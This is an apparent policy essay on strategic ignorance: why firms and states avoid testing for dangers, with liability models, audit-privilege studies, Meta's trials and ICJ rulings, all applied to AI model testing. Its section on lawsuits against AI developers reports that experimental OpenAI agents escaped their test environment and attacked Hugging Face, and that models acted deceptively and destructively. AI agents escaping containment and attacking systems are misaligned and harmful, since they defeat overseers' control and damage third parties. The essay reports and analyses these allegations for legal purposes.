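This distinction matches the first two conditions for strategic ignorance, which are that a test was feasible and that its cost was acceptable. AI testing also involves both kinds of uncertainty. A government can find out whether a model completes a given cyber range, but if Barnett and Thiergart are right, no test can show that a model lacks every dangerous ability.

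### When does testing pay?

Dana (2010), in *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution*, turned this argument into a model. His example is a company developing a wrinkle cream that contains nanoparticles, engineered particles small enough that they might pass through the body's protective barriers. The company's decision depends on these quantities:

- **D** is the damage the cream does over its whole time on the market, assuming that it is harmful.
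- **S** is the standard of liability, expressed as the share of that damage for which a court would hold the company responsible. It runs from 0, if the company is liable only for dangers it knew about, to 1, if it is liable for all harm.
- **P** is the chance that people outside the company trace the harm to the cream without the company's own research. It depends on how much public research there is, whether labels list the nanoparticles, and what scientific evidence courts accept.
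- **R** is the cost of the company's research.

Let f be the chance that a test before release finds the harm. If it does, the company cancels the cream and owes nothing. If the company doesn't test, it expects to pay P × D × S. If it tests, it pays R for certain and still faces the original liability whenever the test misses the harm, so it expects to pay R + (1 − f) × P × D × S. It therefore tests if

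R < f × P × D × S

In an invented example, the damage would be $400 million, outsiders have a 10 percent chance of tracing it, and a $6 million test has a 25 percent chance of finding it. Dana uses an S of 0.5 to represent a negligence standard that a court might apply either way.

| Standard | S | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
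| Liable only for known dangers | 0 | $0 | $6 million | Doesn't test |
| Negligence | 0.5 | $20 million | $21 million | Doesn't test |
| Strict liability | 1 | $40 million | $36 million | Tests |

In this example, changing the standard is enough to change the company's decision. But S is multiplied by P, so a stricter standard achieves little if victims can't trace the harm. If outsiders had only a 5 percent chance of tracing it, the figures for strict liability would fall to $20 million and $21 million, and the company wouldn't test under any of the three standards.

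Testing a product that is already on sale carries a further risk, because a bad result exposes the company to claims from people who might otherwise never have discovered that the product harmed them. Dana gives an extreme case in which the test is free and certain to find any harm. If the company tests and withdraws the product, it owes $3 million for the harm already done. If it doesn't test, its eventual liability could be $400 million, but outsiders have only a 0.7 percent chance of tracing the harm, so it expects to pay $2.8 million, which is $200,000 less than if it had tested.

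A stricter standard doesn't help in this case. If it doubled both liabilities, the company would expect to pay $6 million with the test and $5.6 million without it. The company would test if the law doubled only its liability for harm that outsiders discovered. Dana considered such a rule but noted that American states had no tradition of setting different standards in this way, and he expected strong political opposition.

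Dana's formulas leave out the profit a company loses when it withdraws a product. They also assume the product is harmful, whereas a company that saw a one-in-five chance of harm would count only a fifth of the savings from testing. Both simplifications make testing look more attractive than it is to a real company. Dana also leaves out any sales a company might gain from a good result, but Wagner thinks these are small for chemicals because buyers tend to assume that products are safe.

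A company has more reason to test its product when other companies have published tests of similar ones, because outsiders are then more likely to trace any harm it causes. This is the opposite of the effect in Xu and Suen's model, because Dana's company wants to limit what it will owe, not to influence what an audience believes. But Dana's companies also have a reason to wait, since a competitor may test an identical product and let them learn the result without paying for a test.

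### How the standards of liability compare

Firms have the clearest reason to stay ignorant under knowledge-triggered liability, which makes them liable only for dangers they knew about. Once a firm discovers a danger, it must warn its customers, withdraw the product or become liable for further sales. Dana doubts that any American court has fully adopted this standard for products. Strict liability is at the other extreme. In 1982, New Jersey's supreme court appeared to apply it to asbestos, holding manufacturers liable even for dangers they could not have discovered when they sold the product.

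Most American courts take a position in between, holding a manufacturer liable for dangers it knew or should have known about. European and Japanese law is similar. Dana and others regard this standard as a form of negligence, although American lawyers often call product liability "strict". The standard relies on constructive knowledge, which is knowledge the law attributes to a party that should have had it. How far it discourages ignorance depends on how much investigation courts think a reasonable firm would have done.

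Polinsky and Shavell extended their disclosure model to cover liability. Under their negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care in making the product. Meeting the legal standard costs less than paying damages, so every firm meets it and none pays damages. Buyers still bear any harm, so they want to know how dangerous the product is. Bad news therefore reduces a firm's sales, just as it does when there is no liability, and firms still gather more information if they are allowed to hide it.

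Under strict liability, the firm compensates buyers for all harm, so they no longer care how dangerous the product is. A bad test result doesn't drive them away, even if the firm has to disclose it. The firm still wants to know how much compensation it will owe so that it can set the right price. Because it will pay for the harm whether it tests or not, it has no reason to refuse a free test.

Strict liability doesn't necessarily produce the most testing, though. In Polinsky and Shavell's numerical example, leaving aside the cost of taking care, information is worth 0.175 to a strictly liable firm, the same as under mandatory disclosure without liability. That is too little to pay for even the cheaper test, which firms did run under voluntary disclosure. Strict liability removes the fear of a bad result, but also the extra profit from publishing good results and hiding bad ones.

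Liability law can even give a firm a reason to disclose a product's dangers. If careful use reduces the harm, and the law denies compensation to careless buyers, the firm gains by warning buyers so that they take suitable precautions.

All of this assumes that the firm pays for every injury. In Dana's model, that means P and S both equal 1, and a free test is then always worth running because it limits a liability that the firm can't otherwise escape. When P is low, the firm can be better off not testing, as with Dana's free and perfect test. Wagner had made much the same objection to an earlier article in which Shavell argued that strict liability would lead firms to obtain the right amount of information. Wagner wrote that Shavell had assumed victims have some other way to prove their case. For an AI model, the effect of strict liability would therefore depend heavily on whether investigators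 could link an attack to the model that helped carry it out.

### Can failing to test be negligent?

American courts have long said that manufacturers have a duty to test. Wagner cites a 1953 federal appeals court ruling that a truck manufacturer should have run available tests that would have revealed a hidden flaw. In 1970, a California court found it unreasonable for a company to sell heart catheter tubing without testing the strength and thickness of its walls. In 1973, a federal appeals court told asbestos manufacturers that they had to keep up with scientific knowledge and, more importantly, test their products. One lawyer reads a 1969 decision to mean that a manufacturer can also breach the duty by testing too few samples or by ignoring the conditions in which people will actually use the product.

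Dana quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law: "A seller is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal." On paper, a firm that skips a reasonable test is therefore in the same legal position as one that ran it and saw the result.

Even when a manufacturer has breached its duty to test, the injured person must still prove that the product caused the harm. Someone hurt by a broken truck part or a torn catheter tube can usually do this without the missing test, and so can someone with a disease that only asbestos causes, but someone with a common cancer usually can't. Wagner calls this law circular, because a manufacturer can escape liability when its own failure to test leaves the victim without proof.

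The victim must also show what a reasonable test would have found, even though nobody ran one. A court can attribute knowledge of a danger to a firm only if someone can establish that testing would have revealed it. Dana cites the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld, who calls this requirement "extraordinarily demanding" and thinks it protects manufacturers from liability for many dangers they could have discovered.

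Lin (2010), in *Deciphering the Chemical Soup*, describes how courts have made proof harder still. In 1993, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check for themselves whether the methods behind scientific testimony were reliable, and many have since excluded experts called by injured people. Courts often also want evidence that exposure at least doubled the victim's risk. But Lin notes that a person who claims a manufacturer failed to warn that its product might be harmful may be able to win without proving that the product is harmful.

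The law treats a firm that destroys evidence more harshly than one that never creates it. Wagner points out that if a defendant destroys records that are central to a case, some courts require it to prove that it was not to blame and did not cause the harm. Courts don't usually shift the burden to a firm that never commissioned a study, even though the victim lacks the same information in either case. Avoiding a test is therefore safer for the firm than running one and destroying the result.

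Criminal courts can treat a person's deliberate attempt to stay ignorant of the criminal nature of an act as a substitute for knowledge (Sarch 2019, *Criminally Ignorant*). The same approach would do little for victims of an untested chemical. Even if a court treated the manufacturer as having known of the danger, the victims would still have to prove that the chemical was dangerous and had harmed them.

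### Proposals to remove the reward

Dana proposes relieving firms of some liability if they test voluntarily. In his example, a company that no longer owed the $3 million for harm already done would have no reason, as far as liability is concerned, to refuse the free test. The relief would not cover a failure to act on known dangers. Firms would have to make their results public and carry insurance, so that injured people could still be compensated.

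He would also require firms to test both before and after release. If the relief applied to any firm that tested after release, some might skip the earlier tests that could have kept a dangerous product off the market. Dana had made a similar argument about proposals to waive penalties for violations that companies find in internal audits. Forgiving these violations encourages companies to look for them, but can weaken their reasons to prevent them.

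Lahav (2020), in *The Knowledge Remedy*, proposes that courts order a firm guilty of misconduct to fund independent studies of the risks it has created. Lahav's main example is the chemical company DuPont, which polluted drinking water in West Virginia with C8, a chemical used to make Teflon. DuPont had known since the 1980s that C8 might cause cancer, but decided not to study it further because it was useful and profitable. When residents sued in 2001, a trial court ordered DuPont to pay for testing their blood. An appeals court overturned the order, ruling that each side must pay to prove its own case.

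DuPont later agreed to a settlement that had much the same effect. It committed $107 million to a community health study, which collected blood samples and information from about 69,000 people. If independent scientists found a probable link between C8 and a disease, DuPont would stop disputing that the chemical could cause it. If they found none, the residents would give up their claims. The scientists found probable links to some diseases, and about 3,500 people then sued.

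*When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2023), a later article by Wagner, builds on Lahav's idea. Wagner now argues that tort law should let victims force large organisations to reveal the harm they cause. Corporations would have to disclose what they know and rigorously investigate what they have deliberately avoided finding out. Unlike a duty to disclose existing results, this would not reward a firm for having no results.

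A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, objects that Lahav has not clearly identified the wrong that a court would be redressing. If the victims can't yet prove that the firm injured them, the court needs some other reason to make it pay. Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal*, a hostile commentary, adds that a single population study rarely demonstrates causation, so an order to fund one may not settle whether the firm caused the harm. The DuPont study was unusually large, and the parties had agreed in advance what its findings would mean.

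The remedy also depends on evidence of misconduct, and much of that evidence came from DuPont's own files. Its supplier had warned it, and it had moved women who were or might become pregnant away from C8. The residents would have had a weaker case for making a firm pay if it had never looked into the chemical.

Lin's proposal avoids this problem by treating the failure to test as a public nuisance, a wrong against the whole community. Nobody would have to prove a physical injury, because the missing information would count as the harm. A court could then order a firm to test before anyone fell ill, but it would have to decide which tests were adequate, much as a regulator does.

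## Do firms look less when findings can be used against them?

In theory, a firm will test less if it fears that its findings could be used against it. It could also run the test and write little down, or keep a full record and show it to nobody. Only a firm that skips the test is strategically ignorant. Evidence from chemicals, pollution and social media suggests that firms often keep damaging findings to themselves. The evidence on whether they test less is much weaker.

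### Chemicals without safety data

In 1997, Wagner reported that more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce had no available toxicity research. Her legal argument predicted that manufacturers would choose ignorance, and she took such figures as confirmation. But she blamed failures in the market and in government regulation as well as the courts.

The figure doesn't establish how much testing firms had done, because a manufacturer can run a study and keep the results to itself. DuPont, for example, had information about C8 that the people drinking the water lacked. Some of the 80 percent may therefore reflect firms disclosing less rather than testing less, although firms probably hadn't secretly studied most of the chemicals on the market.

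Even if the studies never existed, cost could explain much of the gap. A firm selling small amounts of a chemical might never earn back the price of a full cancer test, so it might not run one even if nobody could sue it.

Cost is a weaker explanation when a firm does no research at all, because cheaper screening tests existed. A firm that skips even those may fear the results, but it may also be indifferent, like State E.

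To separate these motives, researchers would need to compare firms with similar testing costs but different legal risks. Wagner noted that apparently nobody had tried to measure how liability rules affect testing for long-term harm. In the 1990s, however, American states began to create such a comparison for a different kind of self-examination.

### Do firms check themselves more when the law protects the results?

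In an environmental audit, a firm checks whether its own plants comply with pollution law. By the 1980s, American firms faced complicated rules, growing criminal penalties and large jury awards. An audit could help a firm find its violations, but it also produced written evidence that the firm knew about them.

Many states responded with two kinds of protection. An audit privilege prevents regulators, and sometimes private opponents, from obtaining an audit report or using it in court. The privilege doesn't cover information that a firm must report under another rule. Immunity spares a firm some or all of the penalties for violations it finds and reports itself. *Privilege by Design* (Hester 2022) counted 27 states that had passed privilege or immunity statutes since 1993, and another 19 with less formal policies.

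Firms had some grounds to worry that audit findings would be used against them. Hester, a legal scholar who has worked on audit disputes, cites a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse in which 12 percent of firms said that regulators had used voluntarily disclosed audit results against them, and 9 percent said that their findings had been disclosed involuntarily.

If fear that findings will be used against them keeps firms from auditing, firms should audit more in states that protect the results. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves state lawmakers, tested this by surveying 988 manufacturing facilities in more than 30 states. All reported toxic releases to the government and held at least one major pollution permit. Two officials of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) report the results in *National Conference of State Legislatures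 Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws...* (Stoner and Miller, 1999).

| | States with an audit law | States with an audit policy | States with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities that audited | 78% | 82% | 80% |
| Facilities that audited four years earlier | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Auditing facilities that had ever disclosed a violation they found | 28% | 29% | 29% |
| Non-auditing facilities that called fear of regulators using the report "very important" | 47% | 36% | 57% |

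Auditing was no more common where the law protected it, and over four years it had increased slightly less there than elsewhere, though the differences were not statistically significant. Among facilities that knew their state had an audit law, 62 percent said it had made no difference to their audit programme and 27 percent said it had made a minor one. Disclosure was nearly identical across the three groups.

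The last row shows that the fear was real but could affect only a small share of facilities. In states with no protection, about 20 percent of facilities didn't audit, and 57 percent of those called the fear a very important reason, which is about 11 percent of all facilities in those states. A law that completely removed the fear could therefore have raised auditing from 80 percent to at most 91 percent, even if nothing else held those facilities back.

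A survey of this size could easily have missed a smaller effect. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly 6 percentage points between two of them. Only 41 percent of the facilities approached took part, and those with something to hide may have been the most likely to refuse. The EPA, which strongly opposed the audit laws, paid for the study, although it didn't write the questions or the report.

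The NCSL survey also recorded only whether a facility audited, not how thoroughly it looked or how candidly it wrote up what it found. Since a privilege protects documents, it may well mainly affect what people write down. A firm might inspect its plants equally thoroughly in every state, but ask for a full written report only where the privilege would keep that report out of court.

The laws also gave firms only partial protection. A state could promise not to use an audit, but the EPA had made no such binding promise. If a firm found a violation through an audit, reported it promptly and corrected it, the EPA would usually waive the part of the penalty that reflects the violation's seriousness, unless the violation had caused serious actual harm. Hester argues that this exclusion discourages the firms with the strongest reasons to audit, though by the EPA's count it had applied the exclusion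 fewer than a dozen times among the nearly 28,000 facilities that reported violations between 1995 and 2020.

### What statistical studies add

Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, studied facilities owned by S&P 500 companies. They modeled the decision to audit jointly with Clean Air Act compliance because the same factors may affect both. Like the NCSL, they found no statistically significant effect of privilege or immunity laws on auditing.

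Facilities were more likely to audit if their parent company had been inspected before, was large and visible, or faced a greater threat of liability under Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up contaminated sites. The Superfund result fits Polinsky and Shavell's analysis because Superfund liability is strict. It is weaker evidence against the idea that firms look less when liability depends on what they know.

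The NCSL survey supports the same conclusion. Ninety percent of auditing facilities said that measuring their compliance, and finding and fixing violations before inspectors found them, were very important reasons to audit. A facility that doesn't audit risks having an inspector find its violations first, so it can have good reason to look even if its report has no legal protection. A privilege then changes the decision only for the few facilities that were nearly indifferent about auditing.

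Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) offer some support for the theory in *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance*. They studied manufacturing facilities in Michigan, which passed a privilege and immunity law in 1996, and found that facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to audit. These facilities may be like the worried homeowner in Bar-Gill and Porat's example. A simpler explanation is that badly run plants neglect both their audits and their pollution controls.

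The most favourable evidence for protecting results comes from *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008), which models a firm deciding whether to pay for an audit programme. The programme lets the firm discover pollution accidents quickly and limit the damage, but it also gives inspectors a clear record of how careful the firm has been. More firms audit when a legal privilege keeps that record from inspectors. The privilege may also weaken firms' reasons to prevent accidents, because a careless firm has less to fear from an inspection. The model alone can't show which effect is larger.

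They then compared the emissions of 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003, a total of 22,408 observations. They controlled for lasting differences between industries and states, and for nationwide changes from year to year. Privilege laws reduced toxic emissions by about 8 to 16 percent of the average, depending on the statistical model. Complete immunity increased emissions by about 5 to 12 percent. Laws that only reduced penalties for self-reported violations were associated with lower emissions, but the association was not always statistically significant.

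Guerrero and Innes attribute the fall in emissions under privilege to more auditing, an explanation they kept in the published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (2013). But they didn't measure auditing, and the studies that did found no increase. The two sets of results are compatible if a privilege makes audits more thorough but not more common, though nobody has shown this. The emissions figures come from the facilities' own reports to the government, so the laws may instead have changed what firms reported.

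Khanna and Widyawati also found that privilege laws were associated with worse compliance with the Clean Air Act, which is hard to reconcile with a large fall in pollution. The studies used different firms and different outcomes, so both could be right. In 2022, after almost three decades of these laws, Hester judged that there was still no comprehensive data on whether such privileges encourage good behaviour, and he proposed a field experiment to find out.

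Evidence on disclosure is also mixed. The NCSL found no difference between states, but Guerrero and Innes cite a 2006 study by Sarah Stafford, which found that policies that reward self-reporting generally made firms more likely to disclose violations. Hester notes that the EPA's annual self-disclosures rose by 75 percent after it introduced an online system that automatically resolves minor cases. That increase is weak evidence about serious violations, because in those cases the system only issues a receipt and the firm must wait to learn whether the agency will waive the penalty.

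Stoner and Miller describe a case in which the EPA found that most rock-crushing businesses in Missouri had not run legally required tests of the dust they emitted. The agency gave them three months to come forward, run the tests and pay a reduced penalty. Forty-five companies reported violations at 70 plants, completed the tests and paid an average of about $20,000. The agency pursued those that did not come forward, and the last of these cases ended in a penalty of about $400,000.

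Many of these firms were small and had no environmental compliance staff, so their ignorance may have been innocent. The EPA also combined a discount with a threat, and without a comparison group nobody can say which mattered more. But a legal duty to run the tests had not been enough to make firms run them while they thought no one was checking.

### Meta's research on its own users

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, studied the harm its products might do, and the findings later helped its opponents in court. It had begun hiring social scientists more than a decade earlier to examine how its services affected people. Vanian (2026) writes in the CNBC article *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that this was a way for Meta and its peers to show that they took the risks seriously.

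Meta lost two jury trials in March 2026. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million over failures to protect children from exploitation on its platforms. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube, which Google owns, had negligently caused a young woman's depression and anxiety through her compulsive use of social media as a child. It awarded $6 million, according to AI Productivity's *Meta's Court Losses Set a Legal Template for AI Harm Lawsuits*. The woman had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial*.

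According to The Daily Upside's *Lawsuit Losses May Make Meta's AI Pivot an Existential Necessity*, the two cases rested on different legal grounds. The New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken a consumer protection law by failing to tell users about safety concerns. The Los Angeles jury found the companies negligent in deploying features that contributed to addiction. In both cases, the plaintiffs challenged the platforms' design because American law largely shields internet companies from liability for what their users post.

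Vanian reports that Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, thought the damning findings in Meta's internal research and documents seemed to contradict its public portrayal of itself. Frances Haugen, who leaked company documents in 2021, said after the verdicts that Meta had weighed different ways of building its products and repeatedly chosen profit over safety. Meta disagrees with the verdicts, and both it and Google plan to appeal. A Meta spokesperson told NPR that teenagers' mental health is complex and that no single app explains it (*What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?*, 2026).

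The evidence so far concerns disclosure. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared internal documents that emerged in American lawsuits with the risk reports that Meta and TikTok must publish under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Its *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design in Harm* describes a consistent gap between the companies' public safety claims and their own data. Fewer than 2 percent of young users often took up safety tools such as screen-time limits. Meta had correctly predicted that 99 percent of teenagers would not turn on optional reminders to take a break.

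In 2023, Meta found internally that an Instagram feature suggesting accounts to follow had recommended adult groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months. About 22 percent of those recommendations led to a follow request. Meta had looked for this problem, measured it and recorded the result, although a firm behaving exactly as the theory predicts would have avoided doing so.

Meta may have had good reasons to do this research despite the legal risk. It needed to know how people used its products, and the data showing how few teenagers accepted a reminder would also help it design a feature that more of them used. It may also have underestimated the chance that its research would reach a jury, which corresponds to the chance of a leak in State A's case. Other firms can now raise their own estimates of that risk.

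The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, which summarizes the CNBC article, warns that if courts treat internal studies of harm as liabilities, companies may become less willing to examine that harm openly. It says this would be especially serious for AI tools, whose long-term effects on users remain largely unknown. The verdicts can't confirm this prediction, because they concern research that Meta had already done.

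The forecast also depends on what companies think Meta did wrong. One company could conclude that it should stop studying its users. But the New Mexico jury penalized Meta for failing to tell users about dangers, so another could conclude that it should keep studying them and publish more. A company that expects a bad result, and expects that publishing it would drive away many customers, will find stopping more attractive.

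### Lawsuits against AI developers

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over events during the company's own tests. In July, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. The state argues in the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, with their safeguards reduced or removed. OpenAI says it has improved safety since the summer (Wells 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

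In its suit, California relies partly on OpenAI's own statements. It says the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively when trying to finish a task. It also cites OpenAI's recent admission to the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated the figure when he announced the suit.

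A developer that kept no count of such incidents would have had no figure to admit, which could encourage others to record less. But California also treats OpenAI's ignorance as a fault. It alleges that the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. If a court accepts that argument, a developer gains little by failing to monitor its tests, at least when those harmed can trace the harm to its source.

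OpenAI evidently knew more than it told the public. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports that, according to the attorney general's office, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, about a third. California also accuses it of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If these allegations are true, OpenAI withheld results it had, which is concealment rather than strategic ignorance.

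The suit could still discourage testing more directly. It seeks to hold OpenAI responsible for damage that its tests caused, so a developer can reduce its risk of liability by containing its tests better or by running fewer dangerous ones. The tests it might drop include those most likely to reveal a serious cyber capability. Dropping them would count as strategic ignorance only if the developer was avoiding the results, not if it was taking ordinary caution against the danger of running them.

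Another suit filed that month shows how companies' public warnings can be used as evidence against them. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, asking a California court to restrain them under the state's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with warnings from the companies themselves. The groups cite a Google DeepMind paper on severe harms that human-level AI could cause, and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25 percent chance that AI will go very badly. They also cite Anthropic's filing to sell shares, where the company told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

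Most of these are opinions and predictions, not test results. But a company that sees its warnings used this way could reasonably expect a published test to be used the same way. The suit gives companies a reason to say less, and perhaps to avoid learning things they would feel obliged to say.

A developer can also be sued for keeping a danger quiet. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, Florida's attorney general accuses them of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. A developer that finds a danger therefore faces legal risk whether it publishes the finding or not. Publishing may be safer than staying quiet, but never having looked could be safer still, unless a court decides that the developer should have looked.

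Developers still publish information that damages them. OpenAI disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of its own agents, and Google DeepMind published its warning years before anyone could be certain how a court would treat it. A company whose only aim was to leave its opponents without evidence would probably have published neither.

The law explains some of this candour. American securities law requires a company selling shares to describe the main risks to its business, so Anthropic could have faced claims from investors if it had left out a danger it took seriously. California's rule on reporting critical incidents puts similar pressure on developers once they have noticed one. A developer may also publish to persuade other companies and governments to take a danger seriously, or to earn their trust.

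Outsiders can also force a developer to disclose a problem. Hugging Face already knew about the July attack, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret by saying nothing. Similarly, factories audit themselves partly to find violations before inspectors do. This pressure is weaker when a test on a developer's own computers reveals a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet.

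## When does a government count as knowing what it never tested?

If a firm skips a reasonable test, a court may treat it as having known what the test would have shown. International law can treat a state the same way, but only under some rules. *Where is my mind?*, an article on how courts decide whether a state intended genocide, explains that a state can usually breach an obligation without being at fault, and that the standard it must meet depends on the obligation. So whether ignorance protects a state depends on which rule another government accuses it of breaking.

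Some rules make a state responsible only if its authorities actually knew of the danger. Others apply if the state "knew or should have known" of it, so constructive knowledge (that it should have known) is enough. A duty of due diligence requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, which can include finding out whether a danger exists. The International Court of Justice has applied each of these standards.

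### Actual knowledge and the mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain reported 44 dead and 42 injured. Its minesweepers later found 22 more mines in the same channel, but nobody established who had laid them. Britain argued that Albania must at least have known about them, and Albania answered that nobody had proved it.

In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state does not automatically know everything that happens in its territory. The presence of mines in Albanian waters neither proved that Albania knew about them nor shifted the burden of proof. But Albania couldn't simply plead ignorance, because a state may have to explain, up to a point, how it used its means of finding out. Outsiders struggle to collect direct evidence in territory that another state controls,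 so the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as that evidence left no room for reasonable doubt.

A good deal of evidence suggested that Albania knew about the mines. It had been watching the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers in May. Its lookouts had orders to report every movement. Laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, and the nearest was only 500 metres from the shore. The court's experts sent a blacked-out motor ship past one of the lookout posts on a moonless night, and observers there saw and heard it. After the explosions, Albania protested about the British minesweeping but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry, although Greece did so immediately. The court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, because it had known of the mines and had failed to warn the ships, even though its lookouts had reported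 the ships almost two hours before the first explosion.

The court rejected Albania's plea of ignorance because it found that Albania had been keeping watch. Albania was obliged not to *knowingly* let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states, and its own vigilance was some of the best evidence against it. A government with no lookouts would have been much harder to hold responsible. Even with this evidence, Judge Zoričić was not convinced that Albania knew or ought to have known, partly because nobody could say when the mines were laid or what the weather was like at the time.

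If State A tested a model, outsiders would see much less. They might infer that a test had taken place from the developer's delivery of the model, the institute's use of computing power and a former employee's account, but they would learn little about the result.

### "Should have known" and the massacre at Srebrenica

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured the town of Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Muslim men. The Yugoslav government in Belgrade had long supported those forces with money and military aid. Bosnia sued under the Genocide Convention, and the International Court of Justice (2007) ruled on whether Serbia, as the state responsible for Belgrade's conduct, was complicit in the genocide and whether it failed to prevent it.

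Complicity required actual knowledge. Bosnia had to show that Belgrade was aware, while it was still supplying aid, that the killers intended to destroy the group at least in part. The Bosnian Serb commanders had decided on the massacre only shortly before carrying it out, and Bosnia couldn't prove conclusively that anyone had told Belgrade. The court therefore found that Serbia was not complicit. (The International Court of Justice published a summary suggesting that it would be enough if Belgrade "should have been aware", but the judgment itself requires awareness.)

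The duty to prevent genocide has a lower threshold. It begins when a state learns of a serious risk of genocide, or should normally have learned of it. The state must then use whatever means are reasonably available to it. A European Union negotiator had raised his concerns with the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević while the killings were under way. An American general later testified that Milošević said he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, "not to do this", although Milošević denied saying so. The court found that Serbia had breached its duty because Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the risk and had done nothing about it.

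The lack of proof that Belgrade knew of the plan thus protected Serbia from one charge but not the other. The ruling gives less guidance on a state that has never looked for a danger. Belgrade had received warnings, so the court did not have to decide how hard a state must search for a danger that nobody has pointed out. The court also confined its reasoning to the Genocide Convention and left open whether states have any general duty to stop others from breaking international law.

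Even where the standard is "should have known", a state may owe little for its ignorance. A state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. Bosnia received no compensation for Serbia's breach, because the International Court of Justice couldn't be sufficiently certain that Serbian action would have stopped the Srebrenica massacre. If similar rules applied to AI, a state would owe nothing for skipping a test on a model that never caused harm. If the model did cause harm, the victims might have to show that a test would have led the state to prevent it.

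### A duty to find out

A state can also breach a duty of due diligence simply by failing to investigate. Uruguay had authorized two pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina, and a treaty between them required both to protect the river from pollution. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that this duty included monitoring private companies as well as public bodies. It also held that a state would not have exercised due diligence if it planned works likely to affect the river and didn't assess their effects.

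The court added that general international law may now require such an assessment whenever a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. The state must carry out the assessment before the activity starts and monitor the effects for as long as necessary. This rule comes closer to a duty to test than anything in the other judgments, because a state cannot use ignorance as an excuse when it had a duty to find out.

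The duty is loose, however, because the court found that neither the treaty nor general international law specified what an assessment must contain. Each state could decide for itself, taking into account the project's size and likely effects. The court rejected Argentina's complaint that Uruguay had not properly considered other sites, noting that the company had evaluated four. A government that tested a powerful AI model with just a few questions might be open to challenge for lack of diligence, but it could argue that the law let it choose the test.

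The duty also applies only where there is a risk, so a state might claim that it had seen no sign of one. The court limited this defense in a 2015 judgment on disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Under that judgment, a state must find out whether a risk exists before it begins an activity that could harm another state's environment.

Uruguay did lose on the duty to share information. It had authorized the mills without first informing the joint river commission or notifying Argentina of the plans, both of which the treaty required. The companies had given the commission some information, but the court held that this couldn't replace information from the government. Argentina asked for the completed mill to be dismantled. The court refused and treated its finding of wrongdoing as a sufficient remedy.

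Releasing an AI model resembles opening a mill in that a private company acts with a government's permission and people in another country may suffer. But the court was discussing industrial pollution, so State A could argue that the rule doesn't cover software. It could also argue that criminals who misuse a model cause the harm, not the company that released it. A court might reject both arguments, but other governments can't yet count on that.

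### Is choosing not to know as bad as knowing?

American criminal law treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge under a doctrine called "willful blindness". The US Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a patent case in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) and set out its main elements. A person must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company accused of infringement had copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The lawyer missed the competitor's patent, and the Court treated the company as having known that it was infringing.

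State C's quiz resembles the lawyer's search because both checks are set up so that they will probably find nothing. State A, which doesn't test at all, is harder to fit into the doctrine because it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous, and few people would call that highly probable. Willful blindness mainly covers those who are already nearly certain, so a government with a moderate suspicion can avoid testing for the same self-interested reasons and fall outside the doctrine.

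Philosophers disagree about whether people who choose ignorance are as blameworthy as those who know. David Luban, in *Contrived Ignorance* (1999), argues that it depends on why they chose it. Some people arrange not to know so that they can go ahead with a wrong and deny responsibility later. They may be at least as bad as someone who acts knowingly, since they have planned both the wrong and the excuse. Luban thinks people are less blameworthy if they look away because they are afraid of what they would find, but would have stopped if they had found out.

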